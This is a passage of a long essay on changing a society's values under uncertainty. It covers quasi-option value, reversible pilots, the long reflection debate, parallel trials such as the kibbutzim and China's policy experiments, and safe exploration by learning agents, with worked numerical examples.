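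Arrow and Fisher's result is less general than it looks. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, finds that when a planner chooses how much to develop, and not just whether to, the prospect of better information favours caution only under further conditions. The possible news must also include both good and bad, because a community that would adopt whatever it learned has no reason to wait. But the planner need not expect research to favour preservation. Graham-Tomasi argues that the prospect of better research on tropical forests is itself a reason to conserve more of them now, even though the research may show that they are worth less than people think.

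Few researchers have measured the size of the effect. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that it mattered much less than more conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, 158 people surveyed about Clear Lake in Iowa put a high price on flexibility. They wanted a discount for committing to cleaner water at once, without another year to learn about it, and that discount was more than 75% of the total they would pay. The Costa Rican result may be the better guide for value systems, because careful timing cannot settle how to convert one moral theory's units into another's.

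### When only a trial teaches

In the example, the news arrives without anyone trying to get it. Fisher also assumes that people learn about future benefits "with the passage of time". If the news arrives with probability *r*, waiting is worth only 10*r*, because a community that has learned nothing by the second period can expect 0 whether or not it adopts. Waiting beats adopting at once only if *r* is above 0.4. If *r* is 0, waiting gains nothing, as the OECD chapter also notes.

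Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, pointed out that what people learn may depend on what they do. Graham-Tomasi illustrates this with oil under a wilderness, since nobody can find out how much is there without developing some of the land. If people in the two-period example can learn only by adopting, waiting is worth 0 and permanent adoption is worth 4, so adoption is better, entirely because of the first-period gain. The community that adopts learns too late to use the lesson itself, though other communities could.

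In 1984, Freeman made the same point as Miller and Lad, assuming that any development, however small, reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann accept that learning can work this way but think it unusual in environmental decisions. Oil companies must drill to find oil, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land. They also note that the conclusion depends on how much development it takes to learn something.

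Waiting can answer some questions about a value system, but others are harder to answer without living under it. A kibbutz that kept equal sharing for longer than its neighbours could see from their experience whether private salaries raised output, but it could not so easily learn whether its own members would come to think it fair for income to depend on ability. If Popper and Hänni are right that thought alone is a poor substitute for living through a choice, a community that only waits will learn more about means than about values, and it will learn about means only if another community goes first.

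A reversible pilot is often the best option. Suppose running it loses 2 units of value but reveals whether the new arrangement is good. The community then adopts the arrangement only if it is good, so the pilot is worth 10 − 2 = 8. That is better than adopting permanently now, which is worth 4, or waiting without learning anything, which is worth 0. Getting the same information without the loss would be better still. Now suppose the pilot is less reliable and gives an answer only with probability *r*. If the community waits when it learns nothing, the pilot is worth 10*r* − 2, which is better than permanent adoption only if *r* is above 0.6.

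The pilot must also be reversible in practice. If a bad arrangement has probability *q* of becoming permanent once the pilot begins, the pilot is worth 8 − 10*q*, which beats permanent adoption only if *q* is below 0.4. Degania's year of private salaries was formally a pilot, but it had changed daily life by the time the members voted.

In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) model a planner who can learn what a resource is worth by developing part of it. The more the planner develops, the more likely they are to learn the value of the rest, though information may also arrive without any development. The "testing value" is the extra benefit of being able to learn by developing. It can lead to more preservation, because a planner who would otherwise develop everything at once may develop only part, learn from the result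 and keep the rest. By the same reasoning, permission to experiment could make a society more cautious if it would otherwise adopt a change in values everywhere.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill apply the case for waiting to humanity as a whole. Ord wants humanity to deal first with existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently losing its potential. Once safe, humanity would enter a "Long Reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best, according to the review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. In the passage from Ord's book that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, people finally have time to consider what they truly desire and which future would best fulfil humanity's potential.

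Estimates of how long this might take range from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years, according to *Long reflection*, a reference entry written for the effective altruism movement. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years, which he thinks would be almost no time for a species that might survive for billions of years. In the two-period example, the possible loss of 20 would grow with the length of the future, while the gain of 4 from acting sooner would stay the same.

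MacAskill expects people to need more than debate to reach the answer. The forum post *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes his book *What We Owe the Future*, in which he hopes for a wide variety of cultures and fairly free migration between them. If people leave one society for another, he reasons, this is at least some evidence that the second is better for those who moved. He would delay settlement of other star systems for many centuries. His version of the long reflection therefore allows reversible trials and postpones only irreversible steps.

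In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a more general aim he calls viatopia, a society on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers climb to see where they are, before they know where to go. A viatopia would keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values and decide together. The long reflection is one form it might take.

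### Pauses that can be extended

A pause of several centuries would need more agreement than any government could now obtain. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests starting with a much shorter one. The country that leads in AI might stop frontier development for one month as progress accelerates. Its leaders could then decide they needed another month, and later several more. Alternatively, that country could invite representatives from every other country to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with advanced AI. If a month proved too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate.

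MacAskill thinks a country could pause for a month by itself without losing its lead. The people deciding on each extension would also know more than anyone does today and could take advice from better AI systems.

The two-period example suggests a rule for when to extend a pause. Suppose the first-period gain has already been lost, and each further month of waiting loses 1 unit of value and has probability *r* of showing whether the new arrangement is good. Deciding without that knowledge is worth 0 on average, and deciding with it is worth 10. Another month is therefore worthwhile if *r* is above 1/10. If *r* is lower, it is worthwhile only if it makes later months more productive. Renewing the pause every month, rather than committing to a fixed century of reflection, lets a community stop when discussion is no longer productive.

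### Whether the pause would end

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the long reflection in a 2021 post, *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argues that when many people make similar small choices at around the same time, the results can within a few decades be so broad and deep that reversing them would take enormous resources. In longer extracts in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he explains that preventing this for centuries would require far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics does. He thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

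Defenders of the long reflection can answer that it would postpone only major steps that might be mistakes, such as settling other star systems, and would leave ordinary life alone. But Hanson argues that ordinary life produces major steps without anybody deciding to take them. The mixed kibbutzim are a small example, since their collective side can disappear without a vote. Allowing all such changes would not count as waiting in the sense that quasi-option value requires, while blocking them would require the government Hanson describes.

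He also doubts that the reflection would end. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the reflection might last forever. Degania's three-quarters rule similarly protects its present arrangement.

A pause that ends unless somebody renews it is less exposed to this danger, since a minority that wants more time cannot extend the pause with a veto. Hanson accepts that societies might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important actions, which is close to what MacAskill now proposes. But MacAskill hopes that a one-month pause will grow into one as long as people need, whereas Hanson fears that people who get used to a pause will stop wanting it to end. MacAskill acknowledges a harmful version of the same process,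 "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders use a short hold on power to secure a longer one.

Some participants in the forum replied that even a permanent reflection would be better than extinction or a future in which competition wears human values away. Another argued that people are well suited to a static society, because most of human history was static compared with the industrial era. That makes a pause easier to imagine but also makes Hanson's fear more plausible. Hanson answered that he would prefer an unrestrained version of the world in his book *The Age of Em*, where emulations of human brains run the economy, to an endless reflection.

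This dispute is therefore partly about how bad a permanent pause would be. Suppose waiting has probability *m* of becoming permanent. If a permanent pause is worth 0, like the present arrangement in the example, waiting is worth 10(1 − *m*) and beats immediate adoption if *m* is below 0.6. If a permanent pause is as bad as a bad arrangement, at −20, waiting is worth 10 − 30*m* and beats immediate adoption only if *m* is below 0.2.

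*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a pause could also make people worse at thinking. It assumes that the pause would mean little economic growth, although MacAskill does not clearly require this. Commerce and practical problems reward people who understand the world, and without them ideas may spread because they are fun to believe or useful for attacking opponents. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at others' expense, and they would use moral arguments to do so. The post adds that migration might not keep this in check, because MacAskill also considers limiting any one country's population to stop it dominating the others. It therefore favors reflecting while the economy grows and people settle space. Growth need not be irreversible, but settlement probably is if nobody can recall the settlers, so this alternative gives up much of the freedom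 to choose later that the pause was meant to protect.

### The cost of delay

Delay can have irreversible effects too. In the OECD chapter's climate policy example, a government that postpones cutting emissions avoids spending money it could not recover, but the warming that happens in the meantime may be permanent. A cost-benefit analysis has to include both. In the two-period example, waiting already gives up the first-period gain of 4. If it also did permanent damage of more than 6, adopting at once would be better.

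Waiting also leaves the present value system in force, along with any wrongs it involves. Someone who lives only through the first period loses 4 by waiting and never receives the 10. Delaying abolition to reflect further on slavery harmed people enslaved in 1780, and no later discovery could make up for that. The best argument for waiting also comes from history, because a generation able to fix its values permanently in 1780 might well have made slavery permanent.

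Much of this conflict disappears if people can make urgent reforms reversible, since quasi-option value then gives no reason to delay them. But for some reforms, permanence is part of the benefit. A ban on slavery protects people better if a later majority cannot easily repeal it. A rule against all irreversible steps would forbid such protections. A community has to judge them by how much it would lose if they turned out to be mistaken.

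A related difficulty is that the long reflection is supposed to begin only after humanity has eliminated existential risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's version of the *Long reflection* entry includes the criticism that humanity could hardly do this without first making large irreversible decisions, for example about global government and the settlement of space. Those decisions would settle some of the questions the reflection was supposed to leave open. Shorter pauses do not require humanity to become safe first, but they leave less time between one risky decision and the next.

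### Who will use the options

An open option is valuable only if the people who inherit it use it well. The two-period example assumes that they will adopt the new arrangement exactly when it is good. Suppose they judge it correctly with probability *a*, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 20*a* − 10, which is better than adopting at once only if *a* is above 0.7. At 0.5, the later decision is no better than a coin toss, so waiting is worth nothing. Below 0.5, perhaps because the people deciding later care mainly about their own power, keeping the option open does harm.

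Several writers doubt that the people who decide later will be reliable. *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists human flaws that seem hard to correct even with help from AI, including a tendency to be too optimistic about partial solutions. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* examines whether most people will aim at what is good even after advanced AI has given them more chance to reflect. It also covers what trade and compromise could achieve if only some people, or none, aim at what is good.

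MacAskill accepts that it is at best unclear whether society is wise enough to reflect as much as it should. He answers that a society might be wise enough to reflect a little, and that by doing so it might learn that it needs to reflect more. In the example, a pause that raises *a* from 0.65 to 0.8 doubles the value of waiting, from 3 to 6, which makes waiting better than adopting at once. Each pause would have to improve the people or institutions that make the next decision. If a small group tightened its control during a pause, *a* could fall, even if every formal option stayed open.

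### Keeping what already has value

Another argument for caution does not depend on learning. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something more valuable. He thought that someone who cares only about the total amount of value, and so would replace a valuable thing whenever a better one was available, fails to value the thing itself. He regarded the preference for what exists as a bias that strong enough reasons can outweigh, and he did not extend it to injustice.

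In *Reasons Not to Consider Our Options*, Seidman (2020) defends a form of conservatism about deliberation. He argues that people can have good reason not to consider an option even if it is the one they have most reason to choose. In the most interesting cases, the option involves a loss that cannot be compensated in kind, and it is reasonable to begin by considering only "no-regrets" options. For example, a kibbutz member who loses the common dining hall and gains a higher salary may be better off overall, but the salary does not replace the meals. On this approach, the kibbutz would first look for ways to raise incomes while keeping the dining hall.

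Quasi-option value disappears once there is nothing left to learn. Suppose everyone knows that the new arrangement in the example is good and brings a total gain of 24. No news could change the decision, so a community that looks only at those gains should adopt the arrangement at once. Cohen's reason still applies, because it depends on the value of what the community would destroy, not on uncertainty. If the community gives its present way of life an extra weight *w* for being the valuable thing it already has, it should adopt the new arrangement only if *w* is below 24, and should keep its way of life indefinitely if *w* is higher. Unlike Cohen's reason, Mill's respect for custom would give way to better evidence.

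Moral uncertainty also poses a problem for this form of caution, because Cohen's argument supports conserving only what is valuable, and people disagree about what that includes. Hadar thought that Degania had destroyed something valuable, but a member who had always found equal pay unjust would see much less to conserve. The argument also favours whichever arrangement is already in place, so once Degania's members have built their lives around private salaries, it begins to support conserving those as well.

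The two kinds of caution can also lead to opposite conclusions about a pilot. A community that wants to preserve its options should welcome a year's trial if it can return to the old arrangement at the end. A community that values its particular customs may have reason to reject even that trial, because a vote could restore the old pay rules but not necessarily the habit of eating together.

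## The view that many ways of life should be tried side by side

A kibbutz that fears losing the habit of eating together can keep its dining hall while another kibbutz closes one, and learn from the result without running its own pilot. If the change goes badly, most kibbutzim will have avoided it, and those that kept their halls will still know how to run them. Mill valued variety partly because different people need different lives. Later writers have asked how whole communities can learn from each other's trials, and what a society gains by maintaining several ways of life at once.

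### One community goes first

In the first worked example, a new arrangement was worth either 0.9 or 0.3 a period and the old one 0.6, and a community that could never reverse the change did better to keep the old one. Now suppose there are ten such communities. One adopts the new arrangement permanently, and the other nine watch for one period and then adopt it only if it has turned out well.

| Policy | If the new arrangement is good | If it is bad | Average per community |
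|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| All ten adopt at once, permanently | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| One adopts permanently, nine watch | 8.73 | 5.7 | 6.71 |

In the good case, the pioneer gets 9.0 and each watcher gets 0.6 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.7. In the bad case, the pioneer stays at 3.0 and the watchers remain at 6.0. The expected average across communities is 6.71, almost as high as the 6.8 a community could expect if it could undo its own trial. A society divided into communities can therefore run some irreversible trials that it should refuse if everyone had to take part.

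The pioneer expects to lose 1.0 while each watcher expects to gain 0.9, so every community would rather watch. This is a simple form of Popper and Hänni's public-good problem, and the watchers could solve it if each gave the pioneer a little over 0.11. The trial needs at least two watchers for its total expected gain to exceed the pioneer's expected loss.

If three communities adopt three different arrangements, each with the same independent one-in-three chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. This variety raises the average over all ten communities to 7.03, even though the three pioneers can never go back.

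These figures assume that whatever suits the pioneer suits everyone. Mill's comparison with boots gives reason to doubt this. Suppose the result carries over to a watcher only half the time, and otherwise the watcher faces the original odds. The watcher's gain then drops from 0.9 to 0.3. If the result carries over less than a quarter of the time, watchers should ignore even a success, because an arrangement that worked for the pioneer would still probably be bad for them.

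Keeping the old arrangement somewhere can be worthwhile even after a new one has proved better. Suppose the new arrangement is good and people can leave it, but there is a chance *s* that conditions change halfway through and cut its value from 0.9 to 0.3. If one community has kept the old arrangement, the other nine can copy it and get 0.6 in each of the last five periods. If no community has, assume that nobody remembers how it worked. The community that keeps it loses 0.3 in each of the first five periods, or 1.5 in all, and can join the others later if conditions stay the same. If conditions change, the ten communities together gain 10 × 5 × 0.3 = 15, so keeping the old arrangement is worthwhile for the society whenever *s* is above 1/10. This gain is the option value of pluralism. Waiting also keeps a society's choices open, but it holds back every community instead of only a few.

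### How a local trial becomes a general lesson

The watchers in the example learn the result without effort, but real communities need a way to find out what happened elsewhere, decide what it means and act on it. Theorists of parallel trials have proposed several ways to do this.

The American pragmatist John Dewey argued in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that people should treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them as they observe the consequences. He thought the same about ends, since an aim that looks good at first may look worse once people learn what reaching it involves. Bland (2018), in *The Good, the Right & the Exigencies of Life*, reads Dewey as offering a way to tell whether a community is making ethical progress, unlike theories that offer a way to decide which moral conclusion is right. On her reading, the community's members must take part in the inquiry themselves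 and be free to disagree about every aspect of it. Her interest in this began with consultations over Australia's River Murray, where drought and overuse had left many groups competing for too little water. Agreement on ends there did not settle the means, and did not always move people to act. A community that reports only whether its policy met its aim therefore leaves out much of what Dewey wanted others to learn, including whether its members still think the aim was good.

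Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, thought the states in a federal system could run such trials. In 1925 Oklahoma let a state commission refuse a licence for a new ice plant where existing plants already met the need. A man named Liebmann started making ice in Oklahoma City without applying for a licence, and a licensed company sued him. The court ruled for Liebmann in 1932. Brandeis dissented, noting that the state had regulated ice companies for 17 years before the law and that most of its people bought ice from a local monopoly. He thought judges should not stop a state that wanted to "serve as a laboratory", since it could try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Sutherland, writing for the majority, held that calling a law an experiment did not excuse an infringement of liberty. Later decisions have effectively superseded that ruling,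 according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*.

Brandeis's example of a state experiment was Oklahoma's, but Giberson (2012) points out that it stopped private businesses from running experiments of their own. A society that wants many trials has to decide who gets to run them, because when a state tries a rule, it often imposes it on people who would have tried something else.

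The philosopher Robert Nozick gave that freedom to voluntary communities in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his "framework for utopia", anybody may found a community on any principles and nobody has to join. People choose where to live, so good communities last and bad ones close. Nozick preferred this filtering to designing a society because nobody can state in advance all the rules that a good society needs. He also saw an advantage over biological evolution, because people can revive a discarded way of life when conditions change, while evolution cannot easily bring back a discarded mutation. Communities within this libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. A kibbutz, for example, could require members to share equally or leave.

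Nozick admitted that telling people to leave a community that has changed around them, after they have put down roots there, is less satisfactory than telling them not to join one they dislike. He suggested that members could sign a contract on joining that would require the community to compensate them if it departed from an agreed structure. Such a contract might have given Hadar a claim against Degania in 2007.

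Movement in and out shows which communities people prefer, but little about why. In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998), the legal scholars Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel proposed relying on reporting instead. Local bodies get wide discretion over how to pursue a broad goal, and in return they must share their results in a form that others can compare. A central body pools the reports and raises its standards as some places find better methods. This would work well for schools that agree on what a good education is. Communities that disagree about values will also disagree about what to measure, so the reporting rules could determine which way of life is judged best before the trials begin.

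The philosopher Ryan Muldoon, who has extended Mill's argument to groups, thinks such disagreement is useful. In a 2015 article quoted at length in Schliesser's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024), Muldoon proposes that larger experiments can test ideas of what is right between people as well as what makes a life good. Their results count as reasons because they emerge over time from people with different values, in "a permanent competition of perspectives". Schliesser compares this with New Lanark, the Scottish mill village that the industrialist Robert Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed and educated his workers, made a large profit and concluded that his principles were universal. But he had taught the villagers those principles from an early age, and he published no data that would let others check his conclusions. Because Owen chose the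 principles, trained the participants and judged the result himself, his trial involved very little competition between perspectives.

### Why the best arrangement may lie beyond a worse one

Gerald Gaus used a model from biology to explain why a society needs other perspectives. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he pictured social arrangements as points on a landscape. Higher points are more just, and nearby points have similar institutions. Because institutions interact, a change that helps in one setting can do harm in another, so the landscape is rugged, with many peaks separated by valleys. If each institution worked independently, there would be only one peak, and a society could reach it by making one improvement after another.

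Gaus (2018) gives the example of a society that uses a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote to decide each of four matters: the supply of public goods, the supply of private goods, incomes, and jobs. Its members include democratic socialists, who score each possible arrangement on how just it is.

| Arrangement | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
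| Present | bureaucracy | market | market | market | 50 |
| Officials set incomes | bureaucracy | market | bureaucracy | market | 60 |
| Voters control public goods | vote | market | market | market | 40 |
| Ideal | vote | market | vote | vote | 100 |

Putting public goods to a vote brings the society's institutions closer to the ideal. But while markets still set incomes, the rich may dominate the vote, and justice falls to 40. Letting officials set incomes raises justice to 60, but these socialists see it as a step away from the ideal because it gives power to experts. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". A society must often give up an improvement within reach to move towards something better but further away.

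The 100 is the least reliable number in the table. People can estimate how a society with one changed institution would work because they live in something similar, but they have no such experience to draw on when three institutions change. Even this small model has 81 possible arrangements, and one with ten matters to decide has 59,049. Gaus expects that people who got close to their ideal would see it differently and probably change their minds about what it was. A society that accepts a certain fall from 50 to 40 to reach a distant ideal may therefore find that the ideal is not worth 100.

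Parallel trials reduce this loss. If one community in ten takes the step down while the rest stay at 50, average justice falls by only 1. The others can meanwhile climb to 60, and some communities will learn whether anything better lies beyond the valley. Gaus compares this to a manufacturer that has most of its research teams make small improvements to a product and a few work on radical ideas, in case small improvements never make the product good enough.

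On a rugged landscape, though, a society can try only a tiny share of the possible arrangements. With twenty institutions and three options for each, there are 760 ways of changing two at once and 77,520 ways of changing four. The more strongly institutions interact, the more of them a society may need to change at once, and the harder the results are to predict. That unpredictability favours trying an arrangement over arguing about it, but the number of candidates also grows, so trials can cover a smaller share of them.

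Different perspectives help because they change which arrangements look close. For someone who sees official control of incomes as a stage towards democratic control, the step up to 60 is also a step towards the ideal, so the dilemma disappears. Gaus concludes that people who want to find out what justice requires have reason to live among people they think are wrong about it.

This led him to reject the version of pluralism in which like-minded people withdraw into separate communities, an idea he attributes to Nozick. Members of these communities can act on their own view of justice but lose contact with people who might correct it. He prefers overlapping networks. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian may dismiss each other completely, but the atheist will listen to a broad-minded secular scientist, who will listen to a Catholic scientist, who will listen to the evangelical. Ideas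 can pass along the chain in both directions. However, communities in constant contact may copy each other's mistakes, and the advantage of the three trials in the earlier calculation depended on their independence.

### What the kibbutzim tried

The kibbutzim came close to a parallel trial of a value system. By about 2010 there were 268 of them, with some 120,000 members, in a country where almost everyone else lived differently. Their founders wanted to create people who cared more about the group than about themselves. Members pooled their income and property and used almost no cash. Their children lived in separate houses and spent only a couple of hours a day with their parents. Equal sharing also insured members against hardship, which mattered in the early years, when malaria could keep half of a kibbutz's workers in bed.

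By the early 1980s, members of some kibbutzim were worried about the emotional effects of communal child-rearing. Some people raised in the children's houses described good experiences, while others thought they had suffered lasting harm. Many kibbutzim enlarged members' homes so that children could move in with their parents.

Equal sharing lasted longer. Many kibbutzim borrowed heavily in the early 1980s, when high inflation made debt cheap, and could not repay after the government raised interest rates to stop the inflation. In the mid-1990s, a technology boom increased what skilled members could earn in the cities. From the late 1990s, kibbutzim began letting members keep part of their own earnings, and by 2004 only about 15% still shared income equally.

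These dates do not show that members tested equality and judged it a failure, because a kibbutz's choice depended on its wealth as well as its members' beliefs. In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), the economist Ran Abramitzky used the fact that the debt crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others. He found that richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were also almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep sharing equally.

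### Who stayed to judge the result

Selection affected the trial from the start. The founders were volunteers, mostly young and committed, who joined before anyone knew who would turn out to be productive. Their children and grandchildren were born into the kibbutz, and Stanford Magazine reports that they had less ideological zeal. Abramitzky linked the 1983 and 1995 censuses to see who left. Of 1,577 members in his sample, 343 had left by 1995, and more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. Only 90 of 16,789 outsiders moved in, and they had been earning about 20% less than those who stayed out. The kibbutzim knew that equal sharing attracted people with low earnings, so they screened applicants and made them live there for a year or two before voting on their membership.

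Results from volunteers can overstate how well a way of life would suit everyone. Suppose equal sharing is worth 0.9 a period to a tenth of the population and 0.3 to everyone else. If only people in that tenth join, the average in their community is 0.9. If the whole country adopts equal sharing, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Kibbutz residents were never more than about 5% of Israel's Jewish population in the second half of the twentieth century, so even perfect happiness on a kibbutz would have been little evidence of how well equal sharing would suit the other 95%.

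The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Skilled members left for better pay outside, so their departure may show that equal sharing is hard to sustain beside an unequal society, but reveal much less about how it would work without one. The kibbutzim also had government support in their early decades, which makes their long survival weaker evidence for equality.

Survey results are also mixed. In 2005, members of more equal kibbutzim reported a weaker work ethic but a better social atmosphere and better cultural activities, even among kibbutzim of similar wealth. Earlier censuses had shown kibbutz members working longer hours than other Israelis. As at Degania, the verdict depends on how much each of these things matters.

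Nozick's filter depends on people being able to leave, and the kibbutzim made leaving expensive. Members who left forfeited their homes and their share of the kibbutz's property. For many years kibbutzim did not allow members to go to college, and when they relaxed the rule they favoured subjects that were useful on the kibbutz, such as agronomy. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". He thinks this lock-in helped keep equal sharing alive, because more of the productive members would have left without it. This makes it hard to judge a way of life by whether people leave it. Equal sharing may collapse before it has had a fair trial if leaving is cheap, but when leaving is expensive, people may stay only because they cannot afford to go.

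### China's policy trials

A government could avoid some of these problems by choosing where each trial takes place, instead of waiting for volunteers. China has done this on a larger scale than almost any other country. A ministry tries a policy at a few "experimentation points", often in several waves, and then extends it to the whole country or lets it lapse. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 such trials, which 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020.

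Under the national planning commission's own guidance, a balanced choice of sites is the most important criterion. Wang and Yang tested whether ministries followed it by comparing local income per person in participating and non-participating places the year before each trial. In 80.7% of the trials, the test sites were richer on average. In 50.5%, they could reject the hypothesis that the sites were representative at the 10% significance level. They traced nearly half of the bias to politics. Ministers favoured places where they had political ties, and local officials with good prospects of promotion were keener to take part.

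The same officials worked to make the trials succeed. Local governments spent almost 5% more on the policy area during a trial, but there was no such increase when the policy went national. Ministries failed to correct for either problem. A policy was more likely to go national if a test site happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the trial, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's quality. After a policy went national, places that resembled the test sites gained the most from it. The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), reports the same three patterns of favourable sites, excessive local effort and imperfect interpretation.

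China's system does reject many ideas, since about 46% of the trials never became national policy. But ministries usually stopped expanding failed trials without openly cancelling them, so other places had less chance to learn what went wrong. Dorf and Sabel's reporting rules are meant to prevent this silence. The bias in site selection is not inevitable either. Wang and Yang cite research that found little of it among the American states that lead in policy innovation, so the states Brandeis called laboratories may have this advantage over China's trial sites.

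All 633 trials tested policies, such as carbon trading and simpler licences for new firms, rather than value systems. But people who run a trial of values have at least as much reason to pick favourable conditions and try unusually hard. Wang and Yang could detect this bias because incomes and budgets are recorded. It would be harder to detect in a community's report that its members had come to think their new way of life was fair.

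### When separate trials are not separate

Brandeis's promise that other states would bear no risk is often false. Pollution, disease and debt cross borders, and a community changes its neighbours' prospects when it attracts their most productive members. The Thousand Nations blog post *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), which is sympathetic to Nozick, concedes that real communities impinge on each other and need some way to settle disputes. In the example with nine watchers, suppose a bad result also harms each of them by *h*. Each watcher's expected gain falls to 0.9 − (2/3)*h*, so they should object to the trial if *h* is above 1.35.

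Somebody must therefore police the framework, and whoever does will influence which communities survive. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* recounts this objection, which the political theorist Chandran Kukathas raised against Nozick. A state that protects everyone's right to leave must collect taxes to pay for that protection, and those taxes could destroy communities that produce no significant surplus. These might include the communities that care least about money, which would bias the trial against their values. Kukathas would rather have no state at all, but it is then unclear who would help a member whose community refused to let them leave.

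Children are a harder case than dissenting adults. Nobody asked those who grew up in the children's houses whether they wanted to take part, and they could not leave. The arrangement also helped form the standards by which they later judged it. Nozick recognised that children would need to know about other ways of life, and that a community might want to keep this knowledge from them. Requiring every child to learn about the alternatives would protect later choice, but it would also forbid some of the communities the framework is supposed to permit. If adults may take risks with their own lives that they may not take with a child's, communal child-rearing needed stronger evidence than communal dining did, but that evidence could only come from trying it with children.

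Trials that look different may also share a flaw. The kibbutzim disagreed about socialism, but many of them borrowed heavily in the same years and got into trouble together. Suppose the three arrangements in the earlier calculation all rest on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together. The chance of finding a good one drops from about 70% back to 1/3, and any bad result traps three communities instead of one. The average falls from 7.03 to 6.33, below the 6.71 from a single trial. Extra trials with a common flaw therefore make the society worse off, and the number of communities experimenting does not show whether they share one.

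Some rules work only if nearly everyone follows them. Gaus observes that students in the 1960s could adopt a new sexual morality among themselves and eventually convert much of society, but could not do the same with property unless they retreated to a commune. People who disagree about who owns a house cannot easily live next door to each other. Such rules can still change through legislation, or as people gradually reinterpret an ambiguous rule. In Gaus's youth, American parents could hit a child in a supermarket without attracting much notice. People then interpreted the existing rule against excessive violence more and more strictly, until the same act violated it. But changing rules this way moves a whole society in small steps, which is how a society gets stuck with an arrangement that no small change would improve, even when a very different one would be better.

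If the whole world adopts a single permanent constitution, such as the one MacAskill imagines for a world with advanced AI, no other society will be left to watch the results before choosing for itself. The world is then in the same position as a single community that cannot go back. Regions could try parts of such a constitution first, but if institutions interact as strongly as Gaus believes, a rule that works in one region may work quite differently once everyone has adopted it.

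## The view that exploration needs a guide or the right to abstain

A world with a single permanent constitution has no other society to learn from, and neither does a community about to try something nobody has tried. Computer scientists have worked out that a learner in that position can guarantee nothing without help or prior knowledge. Some conclude that a learner should ask a guide before taking a step that may be permanent, or should be free not to take it.

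### Heaven or Hell

In Kosoy's example of a trap, a learner cannot tell apart two untried actions, one of which leads to a high payoff forever and the other to a low one. This is a case of what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action may lead to paradise or disaster, so the learner can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

Suppose Heaven is worth 1 per period and Hell is worth 0. A learner that picks the left-hand action with probability *p* expects to lose (1 − *p*)*T* over *T* periods if Heaven is on the left, and *pT* if it is on the right. At least one of these losses is *T*/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin minimizes the larger loss, but the learner still loses an average of half a unit per period, however long it lives. A familiar third option helps only a little, because a community that stays with an arrangement worth 0.6 per period avoids Hell but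 loses 0.4 in every period if Heaven was available.

A community with reliable probabilities can still choose sensibly. In the worked example, a one-in-three chance that a new arrangement is good was enough to work out which policy does better on average. But that policy can still do badly in the actual world, and the one-in-three figure is a guess if nobody has lived under the arrangement. A regret guarantee is more demanding because it has to hold in every world that meets the theorem's assumptions.

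### Ways round the problem

Most researchers avoid Heaven or Hell by assuming that the learner can recover. They assume either that somebody periodically returns it to the start or that the world is "ergodic", meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other. In an ergodic world, the learner can eventually recover from any mistake (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*). Fewer researchers give the learner prior knowledge, such as an exact list of forbidden actions or a policy that is certain to be safe. Fewer still let the learner ask for help.

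Some researchers assume recovery less openly, by scoring the learner only against the best it could do from its current state. A learner that has entered Hell then gets a perfect score, since every action there gives the same low reward. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor that starts in the same initial state and chooses its own actions. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the learner's regret after *T* periods is *T* − 1.

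People often judge governments by the forgiving standard. After a permanent change, they ask whether ministers are making the best of the situation. A society stuck with a bad value system could pass that test every year. The stricter standard is harder to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

### Learners that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study "strongly asymptotically optimal" agents, which are guaranteed to meet the forgiving standard everywhere. In every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the value of such an agent's policy eventually approaches the best value available from its current position. They prove that the agent will end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, unless the true world offers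 near-perfect payoffs forever.

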